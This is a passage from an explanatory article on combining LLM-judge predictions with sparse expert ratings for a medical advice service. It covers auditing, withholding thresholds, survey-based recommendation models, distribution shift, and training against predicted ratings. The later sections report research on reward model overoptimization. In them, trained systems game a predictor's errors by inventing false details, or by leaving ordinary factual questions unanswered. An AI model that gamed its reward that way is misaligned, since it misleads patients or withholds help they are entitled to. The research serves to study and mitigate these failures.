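The researchers simulated 10,000 votes on answers from ten models, using a reward model in place of voters. After a start-up phase, the site compared two of the five models then leading nine times in ten, and otherwise picked a pair at random. The researchers built 90% intervals for the gaps between all 45 pairs of models and looked at the gap the intervals missed most often. With unweighted votes, the interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. Adding the judge's predictions without weights reduced that to 0%. When each vote was divided by the probability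 of showing that pair, the interval contained the true value 88% of the time.

The weights matter because a single score per model can't describe every matchup exactly. Without them, the pairs shown most often have too much influence on the scores, and collecting more votes doesn't fix that.

Adding the judge's weighted predictions reduced the squared error of the scores by 30% to 36%, depending on how the site chose pairs. The researchers could identify the best model with confidence in 38% of simulations with random pairs, 52% with targeted pairs, and 74% with both targeted pairs and the judge's predictions.

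Sargent and colleagues then used the extra precision to save money by showing expensive models less often. In a separate simulation, this reduced costs by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one. They also proved that if the chance of showing some pair falls towards zero and people's preferences vary, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate as votes accumulate, whatever the judge predicts. By the same reasoning, the health service should keep sending clinicians some answers about cold remedies, even if its predictor has rated them well for a year.

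### Reusing old audits

Cross-fitting keeps a model from being tested on the same ratings it was trained on, but developers can still overfit to those ratings by using them to choose between models. Suppose they try 20 versions of the predictor on the same 100 test answers and keep the best. If all 20 have a true correlation of 0.6 and their errors are independent, the best will typically appear to have a correlation of about 0.72. The managers would then believe that 600 ratings combined with predictions are as informative as about 1,250 ratings alone, when the real figure is 938. Similar versions would have correlated errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

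The same thing can happen to the system. Developers might read March's 120 unacceptable answers, fix what caused them and run the new version on the same 600 questions. A large improvement would partly reflect fixes made for those particular questions. This effect can build up over months of sensible decisions, without anyone cheating.

The best remedy is a fresh random sample each month. Even if the developers have studied March's answers closely, they can't have fitted the system to April's random sample. Each month's ratings can be used first in the audit and then to train the next predictor, so after the first month the service no longer needs cross-fitting for its monthly average.

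Comparisons between predictors need more protection because developers make them more than once a month. The service can keep a *sealed reserve* of ratings with someone outside the development team, who tests only serious release candidates. That person can also limit what each test reveals, for example by reporting only whether a new predictor beats the old one by more than the margin of error. Once developers have seen the reserved ratings or tested against them many times, the service should move those ratings to the training data and replace them with new ones.

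### Dividing the 600

In its first month, the service should draw all 600 answers at random and cross-fit. From the second month, it could use the existing predictor to flag the 20,000 most uncertain answers and divide the budget as follows.

| Ratings | Selection | Use after the monthly audit |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | Random, from the whole month | Training, and developers can read them |
| 100 | Random, from the whole month | Sealed reserve for testing predictors |
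| 120 | Random, from the flagged answers | Training, and developers can read them |

All 600 ratings count towards the audit, weighted by their inclusion probabilities. About 48 of the 480 random answers will also be flagged, so the flagged group gets about 168 ratings and the rest get 432. If the predictor's errors are as uneven as in the earlier example, the margin for the average rating is about ±0.060. If the errors are equally large everywhere, so the flags don't help, the margin is about ±0.069, slightly wider than the ±0.064 from a fully random sample.

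With only 100 answers in the reserve, the measured correlation has a standard error of 0.064, so we can identify a bad predictor but can't reliably tell whether one predictor is slightly better than another. Keeping three months of sealed ratings would reduce the standard error to 0.037, as long as the system and the questions haven't changed much over that time.

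## Using predicted ratings in deployment

The audit uses the predictions only to improve an average, but the health service could also use them to decide how to handle individual answers. It could have its system write several drafts and send the one with the highest predicted rating. It could withhold answers with low predicted ratings and advise the patient to see a doctor, or ask a clinician to check doubtful answers before they are sent. It could also track the average predicted rating daily to catch a sudden decline.

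A precise monthly average doesn't justify decisions about single answers. When predicted and expert ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the margin for the corrected monthly average is ±0.064 points, but the typical error on one answer is 0.8 points. A clinician could easily give a 3 or a 5 to an answer with a predicted rating of 4. Some of that error comes from the clinician's rating, and the typical error relative to the answer's underlying quality is about 0.5 points. More expert ratings narrow the margin for the average, but they reduce the error on one answer only if they also improve the predictor.

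A correlation of 0.6 is fairly ordinary in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that correlations between LLM judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Even at the median correlation, the typical error on the service's scale would be 0.72 points.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Experts tend to rate answers picked for their high predicted ratings lower than predicted, because a very high prediction usually reflects both a good answer and an error in that answer's favour. Suppose an LLM judge's scores and the clinicians' ratings both have an average of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. If the judge scores a group of answers at 4.9, one standard deviation above average, the clinicians' ratings of those answers will average only 4.5, which is 0.6 standard deviations above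 average.

Calibration removes this disappointment by turning the judge's 4.9 into a prediction of 4.5, but only for the mix of answers used to calibrate the predictor. Several drafts of an answer to one question are a different mix. As with the translation scores, much of a predictor's correlation with expert ratings over a whole month can come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two drafts for the same patient.

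*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Over all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which left only the differences between answers to the same prompt, lowered the correlation to 0.27. By these figures, after calibration across all prompts, a one-point lead in calibrated score between two answers to the same prompt would correspond to a lead of only about half a point in the reference scores.

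To see what this does to the choice itself, Landesberg compared the judge's picks with random picks and with the best possible ones:

share of possible gain = (average of judge's picks − average of random picks) / (average of best picks − average of random picks)

GPT-5 achieved 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on about 500 of the prompts.

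| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The best of these judges is useful for choosing answers, and current models may do better. But the correlation within prompts was lower for every judge, so the overall correlation always overstated how well the judge could choose. The overall correlation is also easy to inflate. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at distinguishing the similar answers. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap.

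A small pilot was closer to the health service's situation because one model wrote all the drafts for each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The 2% estimate is very rough because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

Calibrating the scores can't fix this, because it hardly changes which answer comes first. In Landesberg's tests, calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the share of possible gain almost unchanged. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised that share from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, mostly because the judge stopped giving ties. But direct comparisons did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four answers and limited computation.

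The health service should therefore test how well the predictor chooses between drafts for the same question. Clinicians could rate four drafts for each of 50 questions, which would use a third of one month's ratings. As a rough guide, Landesberg suggests that a correlation of about 0.4 between predicted and actual ratings for drafts of the same question gives half of the possible gain.

### Setting a threshold

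To decide which answers to withhold, the service needs to weigh two errors, sending a bad answer and withholding a good one. Let *p* be the predicted chance that a clinician would find an answer unacceptable, *B* the cost of sending an unacceptable answer and *W* the cost of withholding an acceptable one. Sending the answer has an expected cost of *p* × *B*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Withholding is cheaper when:

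*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*)

If sending one unacceptable answer does as much harm as withholding four acceptable ones, the service should withhold any answer with more than a 20% chance of being unacceptable. The table gives the results for several ratios of these two harms, assuming that 80% of answers are acceptable and that predictions and ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6.

| Cost of sending a bad answer, in good answers withheld | Withhold if chance unacceptable exceeds | Share of all answers withheld | Share of bad answers caught | Share of withheld answers that were acceptable |
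|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 20% | 39% | 74% | 62% |
| 9 | 10% | 62% | 91% | 71% |

In the second row, 87.5% of the answers that patients receive are acceptable, up from 80%, but half of the withheld answers were also acceptable. In the bottom row, the service would refuse to answer most questions. If the managers think that an unacceptable answer is nine times as bad as a refusal, they need a better predictor or a better system, because changing the threshold can't substitute for either.

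The harm a poor answer can do also varies by subject. A poor answer about a cold remedy may waste an afternoon, while one about chest pain could kill someone, so a single threshold will be too strict for some answers and too lax for others. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, which the service can check by having clinicians rate a random sample of the withheld answers. If the probabilities are calibrated, the clinicians should find about 38% of the answers withheld at the 20% threshold unacceptable.

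### Sending doubtful answers to a clinician

Besides sending or withholding an answer, the service can ask a clinician to check it. Suppose sending a bad answer costs $40, withholding a good one costs $10, and a check costs $5 and always reveals whether the answer is acceptable. A check is then worthwhile when sending and withholding would each have an expected cost above $5, which happens when *p*, the probability that the answer is bad, is between 12.5% and 50%.

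With the predictor in the table, that range includes about 47% of answers, or 94,000 a month. The clinicians can read only 600, even if they stop doing the audit, so the service should choose the answers where a check helps most. In this example, those are the answers with a *p* close to 20%, where sending and withholding are equally bad on average. Checking an answer with a 70% chance of being unacceptable helps less, because the service would withhold it anyway. If mistakes are worse in some subjects than in others, answers about chest pain will usually deserve more of the checks.

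It may be hard to tell which predictions are doubtful. Landesberg tried consulting the reference scores whenever the judge's leading scores were close together, but this worked poorly. Measures of uncertainty based on repeated scoring did better, but captured only 26% of the benefit of ideal choices about when to consult the reference scores. For low-stakes uses, Landesberg considers random checks a strong alternative.

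These checks can't replace the audit, which still needs its own random sample.

### Facebook's survey model

Video recommendation systems make the same kind of decision far more often and with much lower stakes. In January 2026, Meta described how Facebook uses sparse ratings to choose videos for Reels, its feed of short videos. Such feeds usually rank videos by predicted engagement, such as likes and watch time. Meta asked people whether they were interested in the videos they watched.

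Facebook asks users one question in a random share of viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, a tiny number compared with the videos people watch.

Many users ignore the question, which can bias the results. If 40% of viewers like a video and they answer twice as often as the others, 57% of the answers will be favourable. Meta therefore weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a Google paper, addresses the same problem in another large recommendation system that learns from surveys. Weights can correct for differences between groups of users, such as new and long-standing ones, but they can't fully correct for pleased viewers answering more often than bored ones within the same group.

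Meta then reduces each answer to a yes or a no. This discards some information, but it makes the model simpler and removes some noise from the answers. Facebook's main ranking model already predicts how each user will respond to each video. Meta trains a small extra layer that takes these predictions, along with some new information about the user and the video, and estimates the chance that the user would say yes. As with regression on an LLM judge's scores, most of the learning has already happened in an existing model, so Meta needs the sparse answers only to learn how to combine the inputs.

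Meta compared the survey model with its previous rule for inferring interests:

| Measure | Previous rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the user's interests, so always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the previous rule. The survey model is clearly better than both, but more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong.

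Facebook uses the predictions at two stages. The first is gathering candidate videos, where the predictions help build a profile of the user's interests and serve as training labels for the models that find candidates. The second is the final ranking, where videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down. The ranking also uses other predictions, so an error by the survey model rarely determines by itself what someone sees.

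In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta gives no margins of error, but the survey results are encouraging because they come from users' new answers rather than the model's predictions.

These raters are users, though, and each user is the best authority on their own interests. Two people can disagree about a video without either being wrong, so the model has to predict each person's answer, and averaging over a panel would remove the differences it is meant to learn. But a patient may like an answer about medicines without knowing that the dose is wrong. The health service could collect and use patients' ratings the way Facebook does to measure clarity and helpfulness, but it would still need clinicians to judge safety.

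### Which question to ask

The wording of the question determines what the predictor learns. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos: how well the video matched the user's interests, as on Reels; whether it was worth the user's time; and a new question, how likely the user was to return to the platform to view more posts like it.

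The researchers collected between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each question in 18 countries. They trained a model to predict whether a user would come back the next day, using 28 days of past behaviour and other information about the user and the video. The model's accuracy was 78.0% without a survey answer and 83.0% with the answer about returning. Adding the answer to either of the other two questions made no significant difference (78.0% and 78.2%). Among users with little history, the answer about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

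Answers to a question about returning unsurprisingly predict who comes back, but they may not show which videos bring people back, which is the information a ranking system needs. For example, someone who opens the app every day out of habit may answer "very likely" after almost any video.

A live test gives better evidence on that. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the answers, counting a 4 or 5 as positive and a 1 or 2 as negative. They left out the neutral 3s because including them made the model worse at separating positive from negative answers. (Videos that would have got a 3 still appear in the feed, so results measured without them may be too optimistic.) Each video's ranking score then changed as follows, where *p* is the predicted chance of a positive answer:

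- If *p* was above 0.76, the video got a fixed boost. About 80% of positive predictions at this level were right.
- If *p* was below 0.38, the video lost points in proportion to how far below 0.38 it was. About 60% of negative predictions at this level were right.
- If *p* was in between, the score stayed the same.

It would also be sensible for the health service not to act on predictions in the uncertain middle range. However, these thresholds come from precision targets, and a service that needs to avoid serious errors should set its thresholds by how much harm each kind of error would do.

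Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), so the effect on return visits was barely distinguishable from zero. Complaints fell much more clearly, with reported content down 1.36% (±0.11) and "not interested" responses down 2.6% (±1.3). The predictor seems to have been better at removing videos that people disliked than at bringing people back. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish any long-term benefit.

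### What other platforms have reported

Little of this was public a few years ago. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles information from a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single items. One reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' answers.

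A correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual ratings would be useless for deciding whether to withhold one medical answer, since it reduces the typical prediction error by only 2%. But it can help a feed that chooses from a huge number of videos. If predicted and actual ratings follow bell curves, the 1% of videos with the highest predictions will get ratings about half a standard deviation above average. Many of those videos will still be wrong choices, but the user can swipe past them.

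Participants also found that users rarely gave anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering four degrees of praise, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative option. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. For example, people answered differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

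Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook ranked political content using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several participants said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys help platforms keep their users. Meta's two accounts now provide some. The Reels account reports better retention without giving a figure, and the other study found the 0.030% rise in sessions. Neither shows the effect over months or years.

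Other work has extended the method. *USM* (2024) uses in-feed surveys to limit negative experiences, because ranking systems receive far more positive signals than negative ones. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) combines plentiful behavioural data with sparse questionnaire answers, which it treats as more direct evidence of satisfaction.

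### When the predictor goes out of date

A predictor learns from particular questions, answers and raters. *Distribution shift* is a change in any of these after training. A new disease may bring questions that the health service has never rated, or a new version of its system may make different mistakes. New clinicians may rate more harshly than the old ones, and an answer that was acceptable last year may be dangerous under a new medical guideline.

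The usual random test set contains the same topics, versions and clinicians as the training data, so it doesn't measure how accurate the predictor will be when these change. The service can simulate each change by keeping all the ratings from one topic, version or clinician out of training and testing the predictor on them.

| Change | Ratings to hold out | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | All ratings on one topic, then the next | Topics with a large mean error or a low correlation |
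| New version of the system | All ratings of the latest version | Errors that were rarer in earlier versions |
| New clinicians | All ratings by one clinician, then the next | A constant error, which suggests severity, or a low correlation, which suggests different priorities |
| Changed standards | All ratings from the latest months | Errors that grow with time |

These tests use ratings the service already has. If 60 of its 600 ratings are about medicines, it can estimate the predictor's mean error on that topic with a margin of about ±0.2 points. If six clinicians have 100 ratings each, the margin for each clinician is about ±0.16. Large differences between topics are likely. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model did better on some subjects than on others, such as cats and politics, so they might need extra survey answers on the weaker subjects.

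Holding out the latest months can't show by itself that clinicians' standards have changed, because the questions and the system may have changed too. To test for a change in standards, the service can mix 50 old answers into the clinicians' current work without marking them as old. If the same clinicians now rate those answers lower on average, their standards have changed. With the rater noise in the earlier example, the margin of error for the change in average rating is about ±0.2 points. If a new guideline caused the change, the old ratings on the subject it covers are no longer suitable for training.

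In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three language models as judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. The training answers came from older systems that solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems. With every training method, all three judges were less accurate on answers from newer systems, which solved 42% to 50% of the problems.

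That result could simply mean that a stronger system's mistakes are harder to spot, rather than that the training data were out of date. But Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the newer systems' answers, and these judges always did better on newer answers than those trained on older answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. So at least part of the loss came from the old data. The judges trained on newer answers also did nearly as well on older answers as the judges trained on those, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers gave most or all of the benefit for two of the three models.

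The same judges usually did worse on problems that weren't in their training data, even when the answers came from familiar systems. The judges were small by current standards, and mathematics has definite right answers, so the size of these losses may not carry over to medical ratings. Even so, when the health service releases a new version, it should probably start rating that version's answers immediately and add the rated answers to the predictor's training data.

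### Estimating a new system without ratings

On the day of release, the new version has no expert ratings at all. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, estimate how people would rate such a system from LLM judges' scores and people's ratings of other systems. They assume that a small number of skills explains all the scores. For system *i*, question *j* and rater *k*, the model calculates:

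Ψ(*i*, *j*, *k*) = sum over skills of (system's skill × question's demand for that skill × rater's weight on that skill)

A set of cut-off points turns Ψ into the probability of each possible rating, much as the steps do in the Rasch model. The method is called *tensor factorization* because the numbers form a three-way table of systems, questions and raters.

Suppose there are two skills, accuracy and fluency, and a question requires 1 unit of accuracy and 0.5 of fluency. People put a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.2 on fluency, while an LLM judge puts 0.3 on accuracy and 1 on fluency.

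| System | Accuracy | Fluency | Ψ for people | Ψ for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| New | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The judge rates the new system higher, but people prefer the old one. Given the new system's skills and the weight people give each skill, the model can correct the judge's ranking without human ratings of the new system. One judge's scores aren't enough to separate accuracy from fluency, so the method needs several judges that weight the two differently.

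The model first learns the skills and demands from a large number of LLM scores. It then keeps these fixed and uses the human ratings only to estimate people's weights and cut-off points. The researchers used ten skills, so the second step has few numbers to estimate and can work with few ratings.

They tested the method on image generators, on language models rated from 1 to 5, and on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). With 10% of the human annotations, it could distinguish systems within individual prompt categories. On the language-model test, that was about 280 ratings, or fewer than one for every two prompts. They then removed all human annotations of one system at a time and predicted its average score or win rate. The predictions were close to the true values on all three tests, and were usually right about whether a system won more often than it lost.

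This is promising, but two of the three tests included only four systems each. The method also assumes that people will weigh skills in the new system as they did in the old ones, and that the judges can detect the skills that matter. If the new version makes a kind of medical mistake that no judge detects, the estimate will be too high. Maia Polo and colleagues list shared judge biases as a limitation, along with margins of error that can be too narrow because they leave out uncertainty from the first stage.

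The method could also help choose which system answers a question. Maia Polo and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena prompts. Llama was better on about 8% of them, and on another 24% the interval for the difference included zero. They conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on these 32% with no loss. This conclusion is too strong, because an interval can include zero when there are too few data to detect a real difference. For the health service, an estimate made without ratings would be useful in the first days after a release, until clinicians have rated a random sample.

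### Checking predictions against new ratings

The service can detect most harmful shifts by comparing predicted ratings with new expert ratings each month:

1. Store the predicted rating of every answer before any clinician sees it.
2. Draw answers at random from everything the system wrote, including answers that the service withheld or changed after a check.
3. Have clinicians rate them without seeing the predictions.
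4. Calculate the mean error and the correlation, overall and for each large topic, version and clinician.
5. Compare these with earlier months, using a stricter test than usual because there are many comparisons.
6. If only the mean error has changed, adjust the predictions. If the correlation has fallen, stop using the predictions for decisions in the affected group until a retrained predictor passes the test.

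Suppose each month's random sample has 480 ratings. In March, the predictions average 4.12 and the ratings 3.90, and in April they average 4.20 and 3.80. The fall of 0.10 in the ratings is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. But the predictor's mean error has grown from 0.22 to 0.40, a change of about 3.5 standard errors. The managers can be fairly sure that the predictor has become less accurate, but not yet that the system has got worse.

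Between these monthly checks, the average predicted rating can serve as an early warning. The service writes about 6,700 answers a day, so a day-to-day change of 0.02 points is more than chance would usually produce. The cause could be a worse system or harder questions, and clinicians would have to read some of the answers to find out. A steady average is weaker evidence that quality hasn't changed. In the example, anyone who watched only the predictions would have seen an improvement in April.

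The random draw has to include withheld answers, or nobody will notice if the predictor starts rejecting good answers about a new treatment. Retraining won't fix that error unless some of the rejected answers are rated. The problem is harder for video platforms, because users can rate only the videos they see, and they may rarely see those the model ranks low. The health service can have clinicians rate withheld answers without showing them to patients.

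## Training a system on predicted ratings

Picking the best of several drafts leaves the system that wrote them unchanged. The health service could also train the system to write answers with higher predicted ratings. This is riskier than picking drafts, because training pushes the system towards whatever gets a high predicted rating, including answers that the predictor overrates.

Suppose the system writes four different answers to a question, each a quarter of the time. Training gradually makes the answers with high predicted ratings more common.

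| Answer | Predicted rating | Clinicians' rating | Share before training | Share partway | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 25% | 53% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 5 | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Average predicted rating | | | 3.50 | 4.27 | 5.00 |
| Average clinicians' rating | | | 3.25 | 3.53 | 3.00 |

This predictor is reasonably good, with a correlation of 0.53 between its ratings and the clinicians'. Early training mostly removes D, the worst answer, so the clinicians' average rating rises. Later training replaces B and C with A, which the predictor overrates, and the clinicians' average falls below where it started. The predicted average rises throughout, so anyone watching only that number would miss this over-optimisation.

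A real system can also start writing answers unlike any that clinicians have rated. If the rated answers were all under 300 words and the longer ones tended to be better, the predictor might predict its highest rating for a 2,000-word answer that is too long for most patients to finish.

### The curves from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true rating rises and falls as a language model is optimized against a predictor of that rating. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller predictors on up to 90,000 of its comparisons and optimized a language model against each one.

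They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written here as K:

K = average of log(probability of an output after training / probability before training)

The average is over the outputs of the trained system, and K is 0 if nothing has changed. Picking the best of n drafts also counts as a change, with K = log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 0.19 for two drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. With d = √K, the rise R in the true rating followed these curves:

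best of n drafts: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers estimated α and β from their experiments. Roughly, α is the early rate of improvement and β is how quickly the predictor's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts, and the gain would be gone by d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

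Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then fitted results for up to 60,000. Larger predictors and more comparisons gave better true ratings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the predictors did little better than chance. That threshold comes from GPT-3-era models. A current LLM judge can beat chance without any ratings, so the threshold doesn't rule out training with less data.

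They also tried a penalty on K, a common way of keeping a system close to its starting point. In their setup, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the true rating at any given K was no better with it than without it.

The researchers attributed the eventual fall in the true rating mainly to outputs outside the range of the predictor's training data. They reasoned that if each predicted rating were the true rating plus independent, bell-shaped noise, raising the predictions would always raise the true rating, but by a smaller amount.

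Some training methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate predictor, but they show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

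### How much training a set of ratings supports

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, further training brings no benefit and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only about 0.7, so it lets the service train just slightly further.

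They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model as the rater. The rule fitted much better than growth proportional to M or √M, but only slightly better than growth proportional to log M. They increased M by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two questions. A service that spread 600 comparisons over 600 questions might do better. The theory also assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover collecting new ones during training.

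### Forecasting the gain before training

It would be useful to know before training how much the clinicians' ratings will rise. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the first part of the curve from items that several people have rated:

gain ≈ A × √K + B × K

A = √2 × correlation × standard deviation of the human ratings

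B = mean of (Q × Z²) − ⅔ × mean of (Q × Z) × mean of Z³

Here Q is an item's human rating minus the average human rating, and Z is its predicted rating in standard deviations from the average prediction. B corrects for bending. If items with extreme predictions tend to be worse than average, the first term of B is negative and the gain slows sooner.

With a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, A is 0.85 and the predicted gain at K = 0.1 is about 0.27 points before the correction. The health service should expect a smaller gain, because the correlation is probably lower among answers to the same question.

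Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in several sets of ratings and tested the forecast on the rest. One test used GPT-4o's scores for news summaries as the predictions and people's ratings as the truth. At K = 0.1, shifting weight towards the summaries that GPT-4o preferred raised the average human rating by 0.068, and the forecast was off by 0.012 on average. Including B reduced the error at K = 0.1 by 8% to 44% across the sets of ratings.

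They checked the forecast only up to K = 0.1, and even choosing the better of two drafts exceeds that. Training runs can go thousands of times further. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), K exceeded 200.

The tests also reweighted existing items instead of training a system. Choi and colleagues did train a small language model, keeping it within the range on average, and it achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given. They measured that gain with another reward model, not with human ratings. The service could use the forecast to recognize that a predictor isn't worth training on, but not to decide when to stop training.

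### What systems learn from a predictor's errors

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the predicted improvement was real. The researchers trained language models with one to two billion parameters on ratings from small predictors, and used two larger reward models to supply the true ratings. On a common scale, between 41% and 66% of the rise in predicted ratings had no matching rise in true ratings. The true ratings levelled off and hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to a penalty on K.

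In the most worrying result, two predictors were trained on data from the same pool and were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but training systems on their ratings led to different faults. One predictor, built on a Qwen model, gave higher ratings to confident, specific answers. After training on its ratings, the systems invented details about nonexistent laws, books and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. The other predictor, built on a Llama model, gave higher ratings to answers that made a show of diligence. Systems trained on its ratings invented details much less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up.

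A health service that trains a system on predicted ratings could end up with one that invents doses or one that tells everyone to see a doctor, depending on the predictor it uses. Testing the predictors' accuracy on last month's answers wouldn't show which predictor would lead to which result.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing some of the predicted ratings with true ones during training, and penalizing outputs that the predictor had overrated. Checking 20% of outputs with a mild penalty worked better than checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large. Judges preferred the trained system's answers to the original system's 71% of the time with frequent checks and 67% of the time with rare ones, barely more than with no checks. Random checks improved the system about as much per check as checks on suspicious outputs.

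Clinicians couldn't check 20% of the outputs, since that meant rating about 61,000 in one training run. Two fixes that took less work lowered the preference rate. It fell to 60% with a penalty on length and to 61% when using the lower of two predictors' ratings, although *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had found that combining predictors helps.

### Training with fresh expert feedback

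Another approach is to train for a while, ask experts to rate the new outputs, update the predictor and continue training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how few expert ratings this takes. Their problem resembles the semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Christiano described in 2016, except that the expert also explains each score.

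The experiments used two tasks, with stronger models standing in for human experts. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on an AI safety research proposal, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Each expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The predictor was a copy of the weaker model.

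Ye and Benton measured the possible gain by training each system directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. Scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of that gain each method recovered with fewer expert scores. Training on scores from an unmodified predictor, which was given only the expert's grading prompt, recovered 8% of the gain for Qwen and 39% for Haiku before over-optimisation began.

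The prompt-based method left the predictor's weights alone and improved its instructions:

1. The system writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. A strong model turns ten of the critiques into a rubric for the predictor. It writes 10 to 20 rubrics in this way, and the three whose scores best match the expert's on 800 to 960 other outputs become the new predictor.
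3. The system trains for 50 steps on the predictor's scores.
4. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If the average hasn't clearly fallen, training continues from step 3. If it has, the process returns to step 1.

This recovered up to 35% of the possible gain, with about 50 times fewer expert samples for Qwen and 30 times fewer for Haiku. Most of the improvement came in the first round. For Haiku, the result was no better than the 39% from the unmodified predictor, so the feedback on the rubrics had no measurable benefit.

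The second method fine-tuned the predictor to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it at fixed intervals. It worked much better.

| System | Expert samples at the start | Added in each round | Training steps per round | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
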